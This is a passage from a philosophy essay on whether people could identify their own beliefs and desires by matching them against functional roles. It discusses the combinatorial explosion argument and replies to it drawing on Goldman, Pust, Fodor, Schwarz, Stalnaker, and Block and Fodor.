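So the huge numbers don't refute representational functionalism, but a functionalist who wants to set them aside needs to explain why identifying a state still takes little work. There are at least four possible explanations.

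### Matching on a few telling relations

Anna might recognise thirst from a few of its relations, as people recognise a half-hidden chair. If three were enough, she would visit 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 states within four steps instead of 11,111, but the number would still triple with each further step. Partial matching therefore assumes that a few relations are distinctive enough to identify a state. To stop the growth altogether, Anna must also be able to recognise some of those relations without classifying more states.

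Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, object to the kind of explanation that would treat partial matching as a shortcut by which Anna carries out the full match. Cognitive scientists who find that their theory credits people with an intractable computation often add that people perform it with heuristics, or rules of thumb. But a quick rule of thumb will give the wrong answer in some cases, so someone who relies on it is not performing the original computation. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend that these scientists instead change their account of what people compute.

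The functionalist would then say that Anna identifies thirst using only the short list of relations, whatever else she may remember about it. The view still counts as representational functionalism as long as the list consists of causes and effects. It also predicts that she should mistake a different state for thirst when that state shares the few relations on her list. People do sometimes mistake boredom for hunger. But they hardly ever seem to mistake wanting something for believing that they will get it, so the cues for attitude types would have to be very reliable.

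A functionalist also can't answer the objection by claiming that Anna only behaves as if she had compared her state with the whole role. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examine five ways of understanding "as if" in explanations of this sort and conclude that none of them avoids intractability. On at least one of these, Anna would always give the answers that the full comparison would give. Her brain would then be solving the same problem, and if that problem is intractable, she can't solve it quickly in every case.

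### Settling in parallel

Anna's brain may classify all her states together, since a brain does many things at once. But parallel processing would not help much if it only meant trying out labellings faster. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons tested a thousand labellings a second, the job would still take more than thirty trillion years.

Connectionist models, which are networks of simple units loosely based on neurons, use parallel processing in a different way. Smolensky, a leading advocate, describes their low-level computation as the parallel satisfaction of many soft constraints, which a solution can violate but is worse for violating. In Anna's case there might be one unit for each combination of a state and a label, such as "A is thirst" or "B is a belief". Fifty states and five labels require only 250 units. Units for labels that go together excite each other, and units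 for labels that conflict inhibit each other. Activity rises and falls until the network settles, and each state gets the label whose unit is most active.

The network avoids searching through 5⁵⁰ labellings, but it may settle on one that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better. If the theory requires the best labelling every time, it may still be intractable, since connectionist theories can be intractable too. A functionalist may not mind such errors, because people also make mistakes about themselves.

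The more serious question is what activates the unit for "A is thirst". The proposal assumes that the network receives information about which states cause which. If it does, and if the connections between its units reflect how thirst, belief and other states typically affect one another, the network has a tacit description of functional roles, and using that description still counts as representational functionalism. If the unit instead responds directly to the neural pattern of A, as a thermometer responds to temperature, the judgement does not depend on functional roles. The variables in Smolensky's models stand for features more fine-grained than the concepts people consciously use, so there may be no single entry for "thirst" of the kind Goldman describes, although a description of its role could still be spread over many connections.

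### Keeping earlier labels

Anna does not start each day with fifty unlabelled states. If she has already identified the ten relata of a new state, she needs to check five labels against ten relations, for at most 50 comparisons. Labelling fifty states one at a time in this way would take at most 2,500 comparisons.

Earlier labels might also help with beliefs whose origin Anna has forgotten. Perhaps she classified her belief about Canberra when she acquired it, and kept the label after losing the information that justified it. However, people rarely classify a belief as they form it. When they learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they think about Australia, and they may not consider whether they believe it until years later.

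This reply must assume that a label stays attached to the right state. If Anna was thirsty at noon and has had a drink since, the label is out of date, and she can discover this only by identifying what she feels now. Even if the state has persisted, she must recognise it as the one she labelled. If she recognises it by its functional role, she has to work out that role again. If she recognises it by some other feature, she relies on something that the purely functional description leaves out. Mistakes can also spread from one label to the next. If she mistakes boredom for hunger, she may then mistake an idle thought about the fridge for a desire to eat.

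This is still representational functionalism when used to explain how people classify new states, because the person matches each new state with a role. Repeating an old label only involves remembering it, which cannot explain how anyone acquired the first label.

### Starting from perception and action

Anna could start labelling at the edges of the network, where stimuli cause mental states and mental states cause behaviour. She does not have to classify light and arm movements by their functional roles, because they are not mental states. They can serve as starting points, like the printed digits in a sudoku. Light from the glass helps her to identify B as a belief, and B together with her reaching helps her to identify A as thirst. She can then use A and B as clues to the states around them.

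Anchors like these also make a dense network easier to solve, because Anna doesn't have to try alternatives for a state whose label is fixed. If anchors fixed seven of the states in every group of eleven, she would have to consider at most four together, and the formula would give 50 × 5⁴ = 31,250 steps instead of 2.4 billion.

The assumption is that most states are only a few steps from a stimulus or behaviour that narrows down what they can be. Maibom offers a difficult case for this assumption. She can sit at her desk with her eyes closed, thinking about her summer holiday, and know what she is thinking although she is neither moving nor perceiving anything. A functionalist could reply that the labels she acquired earlier, when her eyes were open, now serve as anchors. This may be true of her standing plans for the holiday, but it is harder to believe of a thought that has only just occurred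 to her.

This is the most clearly functionalist of the four replies, since stimuli and behaviour were always part of the role. But it can't be the whole answer, because if stimuli and behaviour were enough to fix every label, relations between mental states would be superfluous and functionalism would be hard to distinguish from behaviourism.

A functionalist can combine the replies, using anchors at the edges, earlier labels further in and pruning in between. The number of steps then need not be large, so the explosion alone is not a good reason to reject the theory. But these methods can't make up for missing information, just as a faster solver can't find a single solution to a sudoku that has many because too few digits are printed. Anna can prune only if she can detect which of her states caused which and what they would go on to cause. If Goldman's first two arguments succeed, she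 has little of the information these replies require.

The savings also depend on the list of labels being short. Five labels are enough if Anna only has to tell beliefs from desires, hopes, intentions and thirst. But if believing that there is water in the glass and believing that there is juice in it have different functional roles, she needs a separate label for each, and the list becomes very long. With a thousand labels, even the simple chain could take 49 × 1,000 × 1,000 comparisons, or 49 million. Pust's reply to Goldman depends on whether representational functionalists have to count labels in this way.

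## Whether the functional role of a belief includes what is believed

When Anna says that she believes there is water in the glass, she reports both the type of her attitude and its content. A single theory need not explain how she identifies both. Pust used this point to defend representational functionalism. He observed that Goldman appears to treat the theory as an account of how people identify attitude types, such as how they tell a belief from a desire. But in Pust's view, the combinatorial explosion is devastating only to a theory of how people identify contents. He thought a functionalist theory of that kind was implausible anyway, so functionalists would lose little by giving it up.

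Goldman replied in *Epistemology, two types of functionalism, and first-person authority* (1995). He agreed that Pust had found a real ambiguity, and he distinguished a content-exclusive from a content-inclusive form of functionalism about ordinary people's mental concepts. But he said that only the content-inclusive form is plausible, contrary to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and that his own third argument therefore still threatens the theory.

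On the content-exclusive form, functional role fixes only the attitude type, and something else fixes the content. Anna's belief that there is water in the glass has the same role as her belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Each tends to result from perception or other beliefs, and each can combine with desires to produce intentions. On the content-inclusive form, the two beliefs have different roles, since only the belief about the water makes a thirsty person reach for the glass. The toy theory of thirst was content-inclusive, because x₂ stood for a belief with one particular content. Maibom's Ramsey definition of belief in general mentions no contents, so it is content-exclusive.

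Goldman and Pust both thought that the explosion endangers content-inclusive functionalism, and Pust called Goldman's argument "devastating", a stronger word than Goldman ever used for it. But they disagreed about which form of functionalism a functionalist should hold, and each found the other's choice implausible.

### How much work leaving out content saves

Simple arithmetic gives Pust's reply some support, though the figures here are illustrative and not his. Suppose Anna has words for ten attitude types and can think 10,000 different things. If roles leave out content, she needs ten labels for her states. If every combination of type and content has its own role, she needs 10 × 10,000 = 100,000. As before, the number of labellings is the number of labels raised to the power of the number of states.

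| States to label | Labellings with 10 labels | Labellings with 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 25 | 10²⁵ | 10¹²⁵ |
| 50 | 10⁵⁰ | 10²⁵⁰ |

At a billion labellings a second, checking every labelling of five states would take a ten-thousandth of a second with ten labels, which leave out content, and more than 300 million years with 100,000 labels, which include it. Twenty-five states with ten labels take as much work as five states with 100,000, because n states have 10ⁿ labellings if roles leave out content and 10⁵ⁿ if they include it. Leaving out content therefore lets Anna consider five times as many states for the same effort, but the effort still grows exponentially with the number of states.

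Goldman may have conceded more than he had to. His reply suggests that the third argument needs the content-inclusive form, but a naive search through fifty states is hopeless even with ten labels. When he restated the argument in his chapter for Sperber's collection, he traced the threat to the "extensive conceptual connectivity among mental states" that functionalism postulates and did not mention contents. A theory can connect mental states extensively without specifying what is believed or desired.

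Leaving out content helps much more if Anna can also prune. If her fifty states form a chain, pruning takes at most 49 × 10² = 4,900 comparisons with ten labels, compared with 490 billion with 100,000 labels. If she has to consider four states together, it takes roughly 500,000 comparisons with ten labels and 5 × 10²¹ with 100,000. Without pruning, even ten labels are too many, so Pust's distinction is most useful to a functionalist who already has some reason to think that people need to consider only a few states at a time. The reason might be that stimuli and behaviour settle most of the labels, or that Anna remembers how she classified her states before.

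### Where the content would come from

Pust's functionalist also has to explain how people know the contents of their attitudes, since they nearly always do. If Anna identifies the content of a state by its functional role too, but in a separate step, she has ten types to choose from in one step and 10,000 contents in the other. For five states, there are 10⁵ ways to assign the types and 10²⁰ ways to assign the contents. Checking the content assignments at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years, which is far less than 300 million years but still too long for Anna. The reply therefore works only if people can identify contents without searching through functional roles.

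Anna may be able to know the content of her belief without relying on functional roles. For instance, she might reuse the same thought after "I believe that", and so never need to work out what it is about. A representational functionalist can accept this and still say that Anna uses a functional role to decide between "I believe that" and "I hope that".

Goldman couldn't fairly object that this leaves part of the explanation to another theory, because his own proposal does too. He proposes that people recognise their attitudes by introspection, which explains how Anna could tell that a state is a belief, but not how she knows which belief it is.

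He could object instead that the type of an attitude is hard to identify from a role that ignores content. The 1995 exchange gives him no such argument, but it is an easy one to construct from a familiar piece of folk psychology. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, gives it roughly as follows:

> If a person desires that P, and believes that she can bring it about that P, she will try to bring it about that P.

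This rule seems to be about desire and belief in general because P can be anything, but it has to be the same P each time. Without P, the rule would be that a person who desires something, and believes that she can bring about something, will try to bring about something. This is nearly worthless, because Anna may want the rain to stop and believe that she can open the window without trying to do anything. Desires and beliefs produce action when their contents fit together, and a role defined without any reference to content can't capture this.

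A functionalist can keep the variable, so that a single rule covers every P. The account of desire then leaves open which content a desire has, but specifies how that content is related to the contents of other states. To use the rule, Anna would have to compare contents before settling the types. She can do this if she already knows the contents, and they might even help her. If A concerns having coffee, B concerns the fact that pressing a button produces coffee, and together they make her press the button, then A is probably the desire and B the belief. If she doesn't know the contents, she has to guess them along with the types, so she again faces the longer list of labels.

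Pust's distinction is about types, but the defence he builds on it relies heavily on the claim that people can know contents without using functional roles.

### The shrimp and the forgotten fact again

Pust's distinction is a reply only to the third of Goldman's three arguments. It might also weaken the other two, since a role that leaves out content requires less specific information. To recognise his state as an intention, it would be enough for Goldman to know that it would make him do something towards making its content true, without knowing that it would make him buy shrimp.

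That demands less, but it still requires information about what a state would do, and Pust's distinction doesn't explain where that information would come from. Moreover, the shrimp example is about attitude type. Goldman knows that he *intends* to cook shrimp, and isn't merely imagining it or wondering whether to. Even if he could know the state's content without any further information, he would know only that the state is about cooking shrimp, which is equally true of an intention, a daydream and a fear.

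The same goes for Anna's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. She can know the content without knowing whether she believes it or only suspects it. If she has forgotten where the belief came from and hasn't acted on it, a content-exclusive role gives her no more help in telling which than a content-inclusive one. It may give her less, because the effects it includes are so general that many other states share them. Someone who accepts Pust's reply therefore needs a separate answer to Goldman's complaint about missing information.

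### Fodor's two-part view

Goldman named Fodor as his opponent because Fodor had defended a view of just this shape in *Psychosemantics* (1987). According to Fodor, people think in a language of thought, whose sentences are physically present in the brain. An attitude has two ingredients. One is the relation in which the thinker stands to an inner sentence, and the other is what that sentence means. Aydede states the view in a formula based on Fodor's book and an earlier article by Hartry Field. In slightly simpler symbols, it says:

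> S has attitude A to the proposition P if and only if there is an inner representation r such that S bears relation R_A to r, and r means that P.

Each attitude type has its own such relation. Philosophers often picture the relations as boxes. If the sentence that means "there is water in the glass" is in Anna's belief box, she believes that there is water in the glass. If the same sentence is in her desire box, she wants there to be water in the glass. A sentence is in the belief box if the brain uses it in the way characteristic of beliefs, for example as a premise in reasoning, so the boxes needn't be places in the brain.

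Functional role thus determines which box a sentence is in, and such theories most often use functionalism for this purpose. Shea (2018), in *Functionalist Interrelations Amongst Human Psychological States Inter Se, ditto for Martians*, describes functionalism as a leading approach to explaining why one state is a belief when another, with the same content, is a desire or a visual representation. Since the content is the same, the question is only about the type of each state.

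One reason to favour the view is that it needs only 10,010 items, ten relations and 10,000 representations, to provide 100,000 combinations. Another is that when Anna first learns what an okapi is, she can at once believe, hope or fear that there is one in the garden, and it would be strange if she had to acquire each ability separately. The view also offers a simple explanation of what the belief and the hope have in common, which is that both involve the same inner sentence.

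Different people can believe the same thing even if the belief affects them differently. Anna drinks coffee, while her neighbour Ben avoids it because he thinks it is bad for his heart. Both believe that there is coffee in the pot, but this belief leads Anna to fetch a cup and Ben to put the kettle on for tea. If the whole functional role of a belief fixed its content, they would not share the belief. Hardly any two people would ever share one, since almost everyone differs in some of their other opinions. Aydede reports that Fodor regarded this sort of difficulty as fatal to theories that explain meaning by functional role. A content-inclusive functionalist has to say which parts of the role matter to the content and which are incidental, and it isn't obvious how to separate them.

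Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment adds to the case. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that differs from H₂O but looks and tastes the same and quenches thirst just as well. Anna has a twin there whose brain does everything that Anna's does. Most philosophers who discuss the example say that Anna's thoughts are about H₂O and her twin's are about XYZ. If they are right, contents can differ even when everything inside the two thinkers, including the functional role of each inner state, is the same. Something outside the thinker, such as the liquid that caused the thoughts, must then help to determine their content.

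The two-part view is attractive for Pust's purposes because Anna's brain would only have to register which of ten boxes a sentence is in and copy the sentence into her report. But Fodor's claim is about what attitudes are, so a representational functionalist would have to add that people's ordinary concept of belief has the same two parts.

### Oedipus and the limits of reference

The two-part view has trouble connecting content with behaviour. If the content of a representation is just what it refers to, that content is sometimes too coarse to explain what people do. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it. By the rule about desire and belief, he should have tried to avoid marrying her, but he was eager to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. Aydede uses the example to show that the rule is false if contents consist only of the people and things thoughts are about.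 Likewise, villagers who fear woodchucks may walk calmly past an animal they know as a groundhog, although the two words name the same species.

The natural explanation is that Oedipus had two inner names for one woman, and that the names played different roles in his thinking. Fodor accepted something close to this. In Aydede's account of Fodor's later position, reference fixes content, but where reference is too coarse, we sort the inner symbols by their functional roles. Fodor regarded this sorting as a matter of the symbols' syntax, that is, their form rather than their meaning. Aydede objects that calling the roles syntactic does not make them any easier to compare from person to person. Anna's and Ben's inner words for coffee have different roles whether or not we count those roles as part of meaning.

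His objection is strong against a theory that has to say when two people share a belief. It is less of a problem for a theory of self-ascription, because Anna has to sort only her own symbols. If her brain stores two names in physically different forms, a mechanism there can tell them apart by form, without checking what each name does. A functionalist who follows Pust could therefore accept that Oedipus needs two representations but deny that he needs to compare their roles to know which one he is using.

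Even so, the example undermines the idea that functional role fixes only the type of an attitude. The difference between two beliefs with the same reference depends on how the thinker uses the symbols in them, and to predict his behaviour we also need to know how he uses them.

### Wanting coffee and thinking about horses

Wolfgang Schwarz goes further in *Mental content and functional role* (2024). He attributes the two-part view to Fodor, Fred Dretske and Barry Loewer, and says he doesn't see how it could be correct. His example is a desire for coffee. As a first approximation, its role is to cause behaviour that the person believes will get her coffee. That is a typical role for a desire, but a desire for a holiday or for world peace doesn't have it. So it seems we can already learn a lot about a desire's content from its role.

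On the view that Schwarz attacks, the role tells us nothing about the content. Perhaps the content depends on which objects in the environment cause the representation, or on what evolution selected it to do. In that case the two ingredients should be able to come apart, and Schwarz invites us to imagine a state in which they have. The argument can be set out like this:

1. If functional role leaves content entirely open, there could be a state with the role of a desire for coffee and the content that horses can fly.
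2. Such a state would not be a desire, belief or hope that horses can fly, because it doesn't do what those states do.
3. It would not be a desire for coffee either, because it has the wrong content.
4. There is no such state.
5. So functional role does not leave content entirely open.

If Anna were in this state, she would put the kettle on, look for a clean cup and feel satisfied after the first few sips. It is implausible that she would be thinking about horses.

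A defender of Fodor would probably attack step 1. On Fodor's theory, what a desire makes someone do depends both on its being a desire and on which inner sentence is in the desire box, since mental processes respond to a sentence's form. The sentence that sends Anna to the kettle contains an inner word that the sight and smell of coffee regularly trigger. A creature that used one symbol when it saw coffee and another, unrelated one to guide its search for coffee would hardly ever get what it wanted. So a symbol's causes and its effects on behaviour will normally match, even though only the causes fix its meaning.

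This explains why we never meet anyone in Schwarz's imaginary state, but not why the state should be impossible, as he thinks it is. Suppose that a surgeon rewires Anna's brain overnight, so that the inner sentence about flying horses now makes her go to the kettle. On the first morning we might well say that she has a badly malfunctioning thought about horses. Suppose that ten years later the state still makes her ask for coffee, still works together with her beliefs about where to buy it, and still goes away when she drinks some. By then almost everyone would say that she wants coffee. A causal theorist can agree, because coffee has become a regular cause of the sentence, so the example doesn't refute the causal theory. But it does suggest that we are unwilling to accept a mismatch between content and role for long, and a theory that treats them as independent needs to explain why.

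Two limits on Schwarz's conclusion matter for Goldman. Schwarz argues only that functional role constrains content, which leaves open whether it determines content completely. He is also writing about what makes a state the state it is, not about what people store in memory.

### Mary, Fred and the cello

How strongly role constrains content depends partly on how much someone's behaviour reveals about what she believes and wants. Schwarz takes up an example from Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984). Mary plays the cello at three in the morning because she wants to annoy her neighbour Fred and believes that her playing will do it. Her twin on Twin Earth is disposed to behave in exactly the same way, but wants to annoy Twin Fred. Stalnaker infers that dispositions to behave do not determine what someone's attitudes are about.

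He then makes a much stronger claim, that Mary's dispositions entail nothing about the content of her attitudes. He argues that the contents of belief and desire "cancel out", because Mary will play if she wants P and believes that playing will bring about P, whatever P is. P might be that Fred is annoyed, or that she is ready for Saturday's concert. We therefore can't infer P from the fact that she plays.

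This is partly right, as a small example shows. Suppose we know that Mary has exactly one of three aims: to annoy Fred, to practise for the concert or to stay awake. We also know that she believes exactly one of three things about playing the cello at night: that it annoys Fred, that it is good practice or that it keeps her awake. Only three of the nine combinations of aim and belief explain why she plays, because the belief has to fit the aim. Her playing therefore rules out the other six, but each of the three aims and each of the three beliefs is still possible. With 10,000 aims and 10,000 beliefs, the same reasoning would rule out 99.99 per cent of the combinations without ruling out a single aim or belief.

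If we consider one action and ask only about the desire behind it, the desire could have any content, given suitable beliefs. But behaviour still excludes nearly all combinations of beliefs and desires, and Schwarz calls it obviously false that behaviour entails nothing about content. He says we should compare all of someone's dispositions with a complete hypothesis about what she believes and wants, and that most such hypotheses will make no sense of what she does. For instance, his own beliefs and desires would make no sense of Mary's playing.

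More behaviour will exclude more combinations of beliefs and desires. If Mary stops playing whenever Fred is away, the hypothesis that she is practising for a concert becomes less plausible. But she may still be practising for one and believe that practice does her no good unless Fred is at home. If we require only that a person act in ways that would satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true, we can rescue almost any hypothesis about what she wants by attributing sufficiently strange beliefs to her.

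According to Schwarz, David Lewis looked briefly at this problem in 1983, and J. R. G. Williams examined it more carefully in 2016. Both concluded that if we assume only that people are disposed to satisfy their desires in light of their beliefs, their behaviour leaves too many interpretations open. One can add more substantial requirements, for instance that people should draw sensible conclusions from their evidence, which would limit what Mary could believe about Fred and the value of practice. Schwarz thinks it is unclear how many interpretations would then remain.

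Functional role includes the causes of Mary's beliefs as well as her dispositions to behave, so it probably constrains content more tightly than dispositions alone. If she formed a belief after Fred banged on the wall, that is some reason to think it is about her playing being loud and not about its being good practice. But if we count only what happens inside her skin or at its surface, the role will be the same whether Fred or Twin Fred banged on the wall. To capture the difference, a functionalist can extend the role into the world to include the actual man who banged. Aydede gives the example of Gilbert Harman's theory, on which functional roles are "long-armed" and extend to the things that symbols stand for. Another option is to give content two parts, one that depends on the role inside the head and one that consists of what the thought refers to.

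Either option may work as a theory of what content is, but the long-armed role raises its own problem for representational functionalism. Mary would have to match her state with a description that mentions connections between her thoughts and things outside her, and it is even less clear how she could detect these connections than how she could detect a disposition. If she instead uses only the role inside her head, she will detect the same thing whether her neighbour is Fred or Twin Fred, yet she knows that she wants to annoy Fred.

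### What Goldman and Pust each have to assume

Schwarz's example supports part of Goldman's case. If the role of a desire always depends on its content, an accurate description of desires must take content into account. But the description people actually use may be incomplete, just as their ordinary idea of water leaves out the chemistry. A description can also take content into account without a separate entry for every content, since one short rule may cover many thousands of them. If we replace "coffee" with "a holiday" in Schwarz's account of the desire for coffee, we get an account of the desire for a holiday, and anyone who has grasped the pattern can apply it to things she has never thought about.

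To revive the explosion objection, Goldman must therefore assume that people use functional roles to find out *what* they believe or want, as well as that they believe or want it. Each possible content adds to the list of labels Anna has to try only if this assumption is true. Neither Schwarz's argument nor the failure of a strictly content-exclusive view establishes it. A functionalist could accept that roles include content and still deny the assumption, if she thinks that people know the contents of their thoughts in a different way.

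Pust has to assume that people can know what their thoughts are about without tracing the causes and effects of those thoughts. The example of Mary gives some support to this assumption. If she had to work out her aim from what she does, she would have to decide whether she was trying to annoy Fred or preparing for the concert, and her memory of hearing him bang on the wall might or might not help. In practice people seldom have such doubts. When they do, as when Mary asks herself whether she is really practising or only being spiteful, they already know what the two possible aims are and wonder which one they are acting on. It is hard to see how she could even ask the question if she could find out what her thoughts were about only by tracing their causes and effects.

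## How a finite theory could define endlessly many beliefs and desires

If the role of a desire depends on what the desire is for, as Schwarz argues, a functionalist seems to need a separate definition for every possible content. Anna can believe that one and one make two, that two and two make four, and so on without end, so nobody could finish writing the definitions. This would be a problem even if people never used functional roles to recognise their own attitudes, because it concerns what makes a state the belief that two and two make four.

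In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) raised the problem for an early form of functionalism that Hilary Putnam had developed in the 1960s. On this view, a person is like an abstract machine with a table of instructions. For each combination of state and input, the table gives an output and a next state, or the probabilities of different outputs and next states. Block's drinks machine, with two states and two kinds of coin, needs only four entries. A person's table would be much longer, but each type of mental state would still be one of the states listed in it.

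### Why a list is not enough

Block and Fodor's main argument is short:

1. A machine table lists a finite number of states.
2. There is no limit to the number of different things a person could believe, apart from the limits that memory and death impose.
3. So a person's possible beliefs cannot correspond one to one with the states in a machine table.

Psychological laws probably don't restrict people to a finite stock of believable propositions. Even if nobody could believe absurdities such as 2 + 2 = 17, endlessly many believable propositions would probably remain. Anna's sums, for example, are all true, and if she never gets to the later ones, that is because of her memory and not because of how she represents arithmetic. Block and Fodor admit that this is an empirical claim, since a creature with unlimited memory might still represent only finitely many sums, but they think it very unlikely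 that people are such creatures.

A list also leaves out how beliefs are related, however long it is. Suppose that believing that the coffee is hot is state 417 in Anna's table, and that believing that the coffee is hot and the milk is cold is state 902. The first belief is somehow a constituent of the second, but nothing in the table corresponds to being a constituent. This defect would remain even if one objected to the idealisation in step 2 on the grounds that Anna's brain is finite, so a long enough list might cover every belief she could actually have.

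Block and Fodor compare beliefs with sentences. English has no longest sentence because speakers can apply a fixed set of rules to a fixed vocabulary over and over. This also explains why sentences resemble one another in structure, since similar sentences share words or ways of combining them. Block and Fodor conclude that we should describe beliefs, too, by rules that generate them.

Block and Fodor did not think they had refuted every comparison between minds and machines. A machine can also be in what they call a computational state, which is any state definable by its inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just run through 372 table states. Even a machine with a short table can be in endlessly many computational states, so these could correspond to beliefs. But a functionalist still has to supply a general rule for which state corresponds to which belief.

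### One rule for every content

The usual answer is to keep a variable for the content, as in the rule about desire and belief that Aydede gives. A role stated in this way is a schematic role. With a variable for actions as well, part of the role of desire might be:

> For any person x, any content p and any action A: if x wants p, and x believes that doing A will bring p about, then, other things being equal, x tends to do A.

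Suppose Anna wants the cat to come in and believes that rattling its food will bring it in. The rule implies that she will tend to rattle the food. If she wants the room to be cooler and believes that opening the window will cool it, the same rule implies that she will tend to open the window. The two desires lead to different movements, so in one sense their roles are different, but a functionalist needs only one rule to describe both. Other things are not equal if she has a more important conflicting desire, as in Block's ice-cream example.

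Physicists do much the same with numbers. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, and this single law covers every length up to the spring's limit.

A second rule can deal with the coffee and the milk: for any p and q, a person who believes that p and q tends to believe that p. It would be less plausible to say that a person who believes that p tends to believe that p or q. Anyone who believes that the coffee is hot could infer that the coffee is hot or Canberra is in Peru, but hardly anyone does. Block and Fodor mention in a footnote that a theory of belief has to treat "and" and "or" differently.

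To turn such rules into definitions, we can use Ramsey's technique again. In the toy theory of thirst, x₂ stood for a belief with one particular content, so every further content would have required another variable. Now let the variables D and B stand for relations between a person and a content, and let T(D, B) be the whole list of rules, with D in place of "wants" and B in place of "believes". Then:

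> y wants p if and only if ∃D ∃B [T(D, B) and D(y, p)].
>
> y believes p if and only if ∃D ∃B [T(D, B) and B(y, p)].

Two variables now cover every belief and desire, however many there are, but the two rules given so far are much too weak to define anything. Even a pair of relations that nobody bears to any content would satisfy them, because a rule of the form "if x wants p, then …" can't be broken if nobody wants anything. A serious theory would need many more rules, including some about how people acquire beliefs.

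### Field's inner sentences and Loar's roles

It is also unclear how a brain could stand in a relation to a content, since contents aren't physical objects that a nerve cell could respond to. In "Mental Representation" (1978), Hartry Field answered with the two-part view that Fodor also defended, in which the person is related to an inner sentence and that sentence has the content.

Both parts of Field's proposal are finite. The rules for belief and desire can refer to the form of inner sentences, for instance by connecting any sentence of the form "S and T" with S. A theory of meaning can assign references to a limited number of inner words and determine the meaning of each combination from them. The proposal also gives a literal sense to the claim that one belief is a constituent of another, because the inner sentence about the coffee is part of the longer sentence about the coffee and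 the milk.

In *Mind and Meaning* (1981), Brian Loar used contents to index functional roles, much as numbers index temperatures, without relying on inner sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes roughly this idea to Loar, Field and Block: a person believes that p if she is in a state whose causal relations to her other beliefs and desires mirror the relations of inference, evidence and practical reasoning between p and other propositions. For example, "the coffee is hot and the milk is cold" entails "the coffee is hot", and believing the first tends to produce or sustain belief in the second.

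Loar (1982), in *Must beliefs be sentences?*, argued that such a theory is compatible with a language of thought but doesn't require one. He counted it an advantage that the existence of beliefs would then not depend on whether people think in inner sentences. But he accepted that his theory needs roles that we can ascribe to different people, and that the language of thought has the advantage if there are no such roles. Fodor answered in *A Reply to Brian Loar's "Must Beliefs Be Sentences?"* (1982) that Loar had overstated the contrast. He argued that the only functionalism likely to give an adequate account of attitudes treats them as relations to mental representations.

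Fodor better explains why anyone who can think that the coffee is hot and the milk is cold can also think that the coffee is hot. Loar can state this connection as a rule, but he must leave it to brain science to explain why people conform to it. But people ascribed beliefs to one another long before anyone proposed inner sentences, and if neuroscientists found that there were none, hardly anyone would conclude that nobody had ever believed anything. Loar's version therefore seems better as an account of what "belief" means, and Field's as a hypothesis about how humans can have so many beliefs.

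### States with parts

Block and Fodor also objected to machine tables because a machine is in only one table state at a time. Anna, however, can feel thirsty while she thinks about Canberra, and what she does may depend on both. They suggested that a better model would be a set of machines that run in parallel and communicate with one another.

David Chalmers described a general model with this sort of structure in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996). He called it a combinatorial-state automaton. Its state at any moment is a list of values, one for each of its parts:

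> [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

Each part has its own rule, which determines its next value from the present values of the parts and the input. Twenty parts with two possible values each combine into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, but their rules can be short. If each part's next value depends on only three parts, its rule covers 2³ = 8 cases, so the twenty rules cover 160. An ordinary machine table for the same system would have over a million entries, even without inputs.

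Parts like these could also carry contents. Suppose that one part of a system represents any of 20 things, another any of five spatial relations and a third any of 20 things again. With 45 values, the system can represent 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 contents, such as that the cup is on the table or that the cat is under the bed. A fourth part with ten values for the attitude type would bring the number of attitudes to 20,000. The belief that the cup is on the table and the belief that the cat is on the table would differ in only one part, so their similarity is no longer a mystery. (Anna has many attitudes at once, so a realistic system would need many such groups of parts.)

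However, 20,000 is finite. To represent endlessly many contents, the system must be able to put one content inside another, as in the belief that Ben believes that the cup is on the table, and have room for as many layers as necessary. Chalmers allows automata with infinitely many parts. No brain has infinitely many parts, but Block and Fodor already ignored limits of memory in their argument.

The automaton shows how finitely many rules can govern a very large or even infinite number of states. But a functionalist still needs schematic roles, or a separate theory of meaning, to explain why a certain value of the first part represents a cup.

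### Whether the same rule makes self-ascription easier

With a schematic role, Anna needs only one entry for desire in memory. But to match state A with that entry, she has to find the same p in A and in a neighbouring state B, and B's content must be that some action will bring about p.

She can do this without knowing what p is, just as a locksmith can see that two keys have the same cut without knowing which door they open. If Anna thinks in inner sentences, a mechanism in her brain could check whether the sentence in A occurs within the sentence in B. Fifty states would require at most 50 × 49 = 2,450 checks, whether she can think 10,000 different things or ten million.

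The result is different if content depends only on role and states with the same content need not share any other detectable feature. To discover that A and B concern the same thing, Anna would have to trace the roles of both, and so would have to search through the possible contents again. This gives a *representational* functionalist a reason to prefer Field's version, but it is no objection to Loar's definition of belief, which doesn't have to serve as a method for recognising beliefs.

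Stephen Stich gives a reason to doubt that inner sentences are always a reliable guide to content. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, he argues that how we describe a belief depends partly on what else the person believes. His best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but no longer knew whether he was dead or what assassination was. Most of us hesitate to say that she still believed this. If she had an inner sentence to that effect, a mechanism that compared only the forms of sentences would not have detected a problem. Mrs T herself may not have noticed the problem, so the example is less damaging to a theory of self-ascription than to a theory of belief.

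Readable contents are still not enough, because the entry for desire describes what A and B would make Anna do. If Goldman's first two arguments are right, she often cannot find that out.

### Schiffer's doubt about the laws

Block and Fodor suggest at the end of their article that psychological laws determine which mental states are of the same type. Similarly, physicists sort particles by charge and not by distance from the North Pole because there are fundamental laws about charge and none about distance from the Pole. The quality of a functional definition therefore depends on the laws it contains, and Stephen Schiffer, in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987), doubted that there are laws of the kind functionalists need.

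The difficulty appears when we try to write a general law for how people acquire beliefs. We might start with the law that if p is true, and a person is well placed to notice, she tends to believe that p. But Anna might look out of the window at a fox in the garden and take it for a dog. We could add that she must be able to recognise foxes, that the light must be good, and that she must not suspect the fox is stuffed. These conditions don't help with her belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, since there is nothing comparable to look at, and still less with her belief that there is no largest prime number. If no single law covers all three beliefs, the functionalist must again make a list, with separate laws for separate contents.

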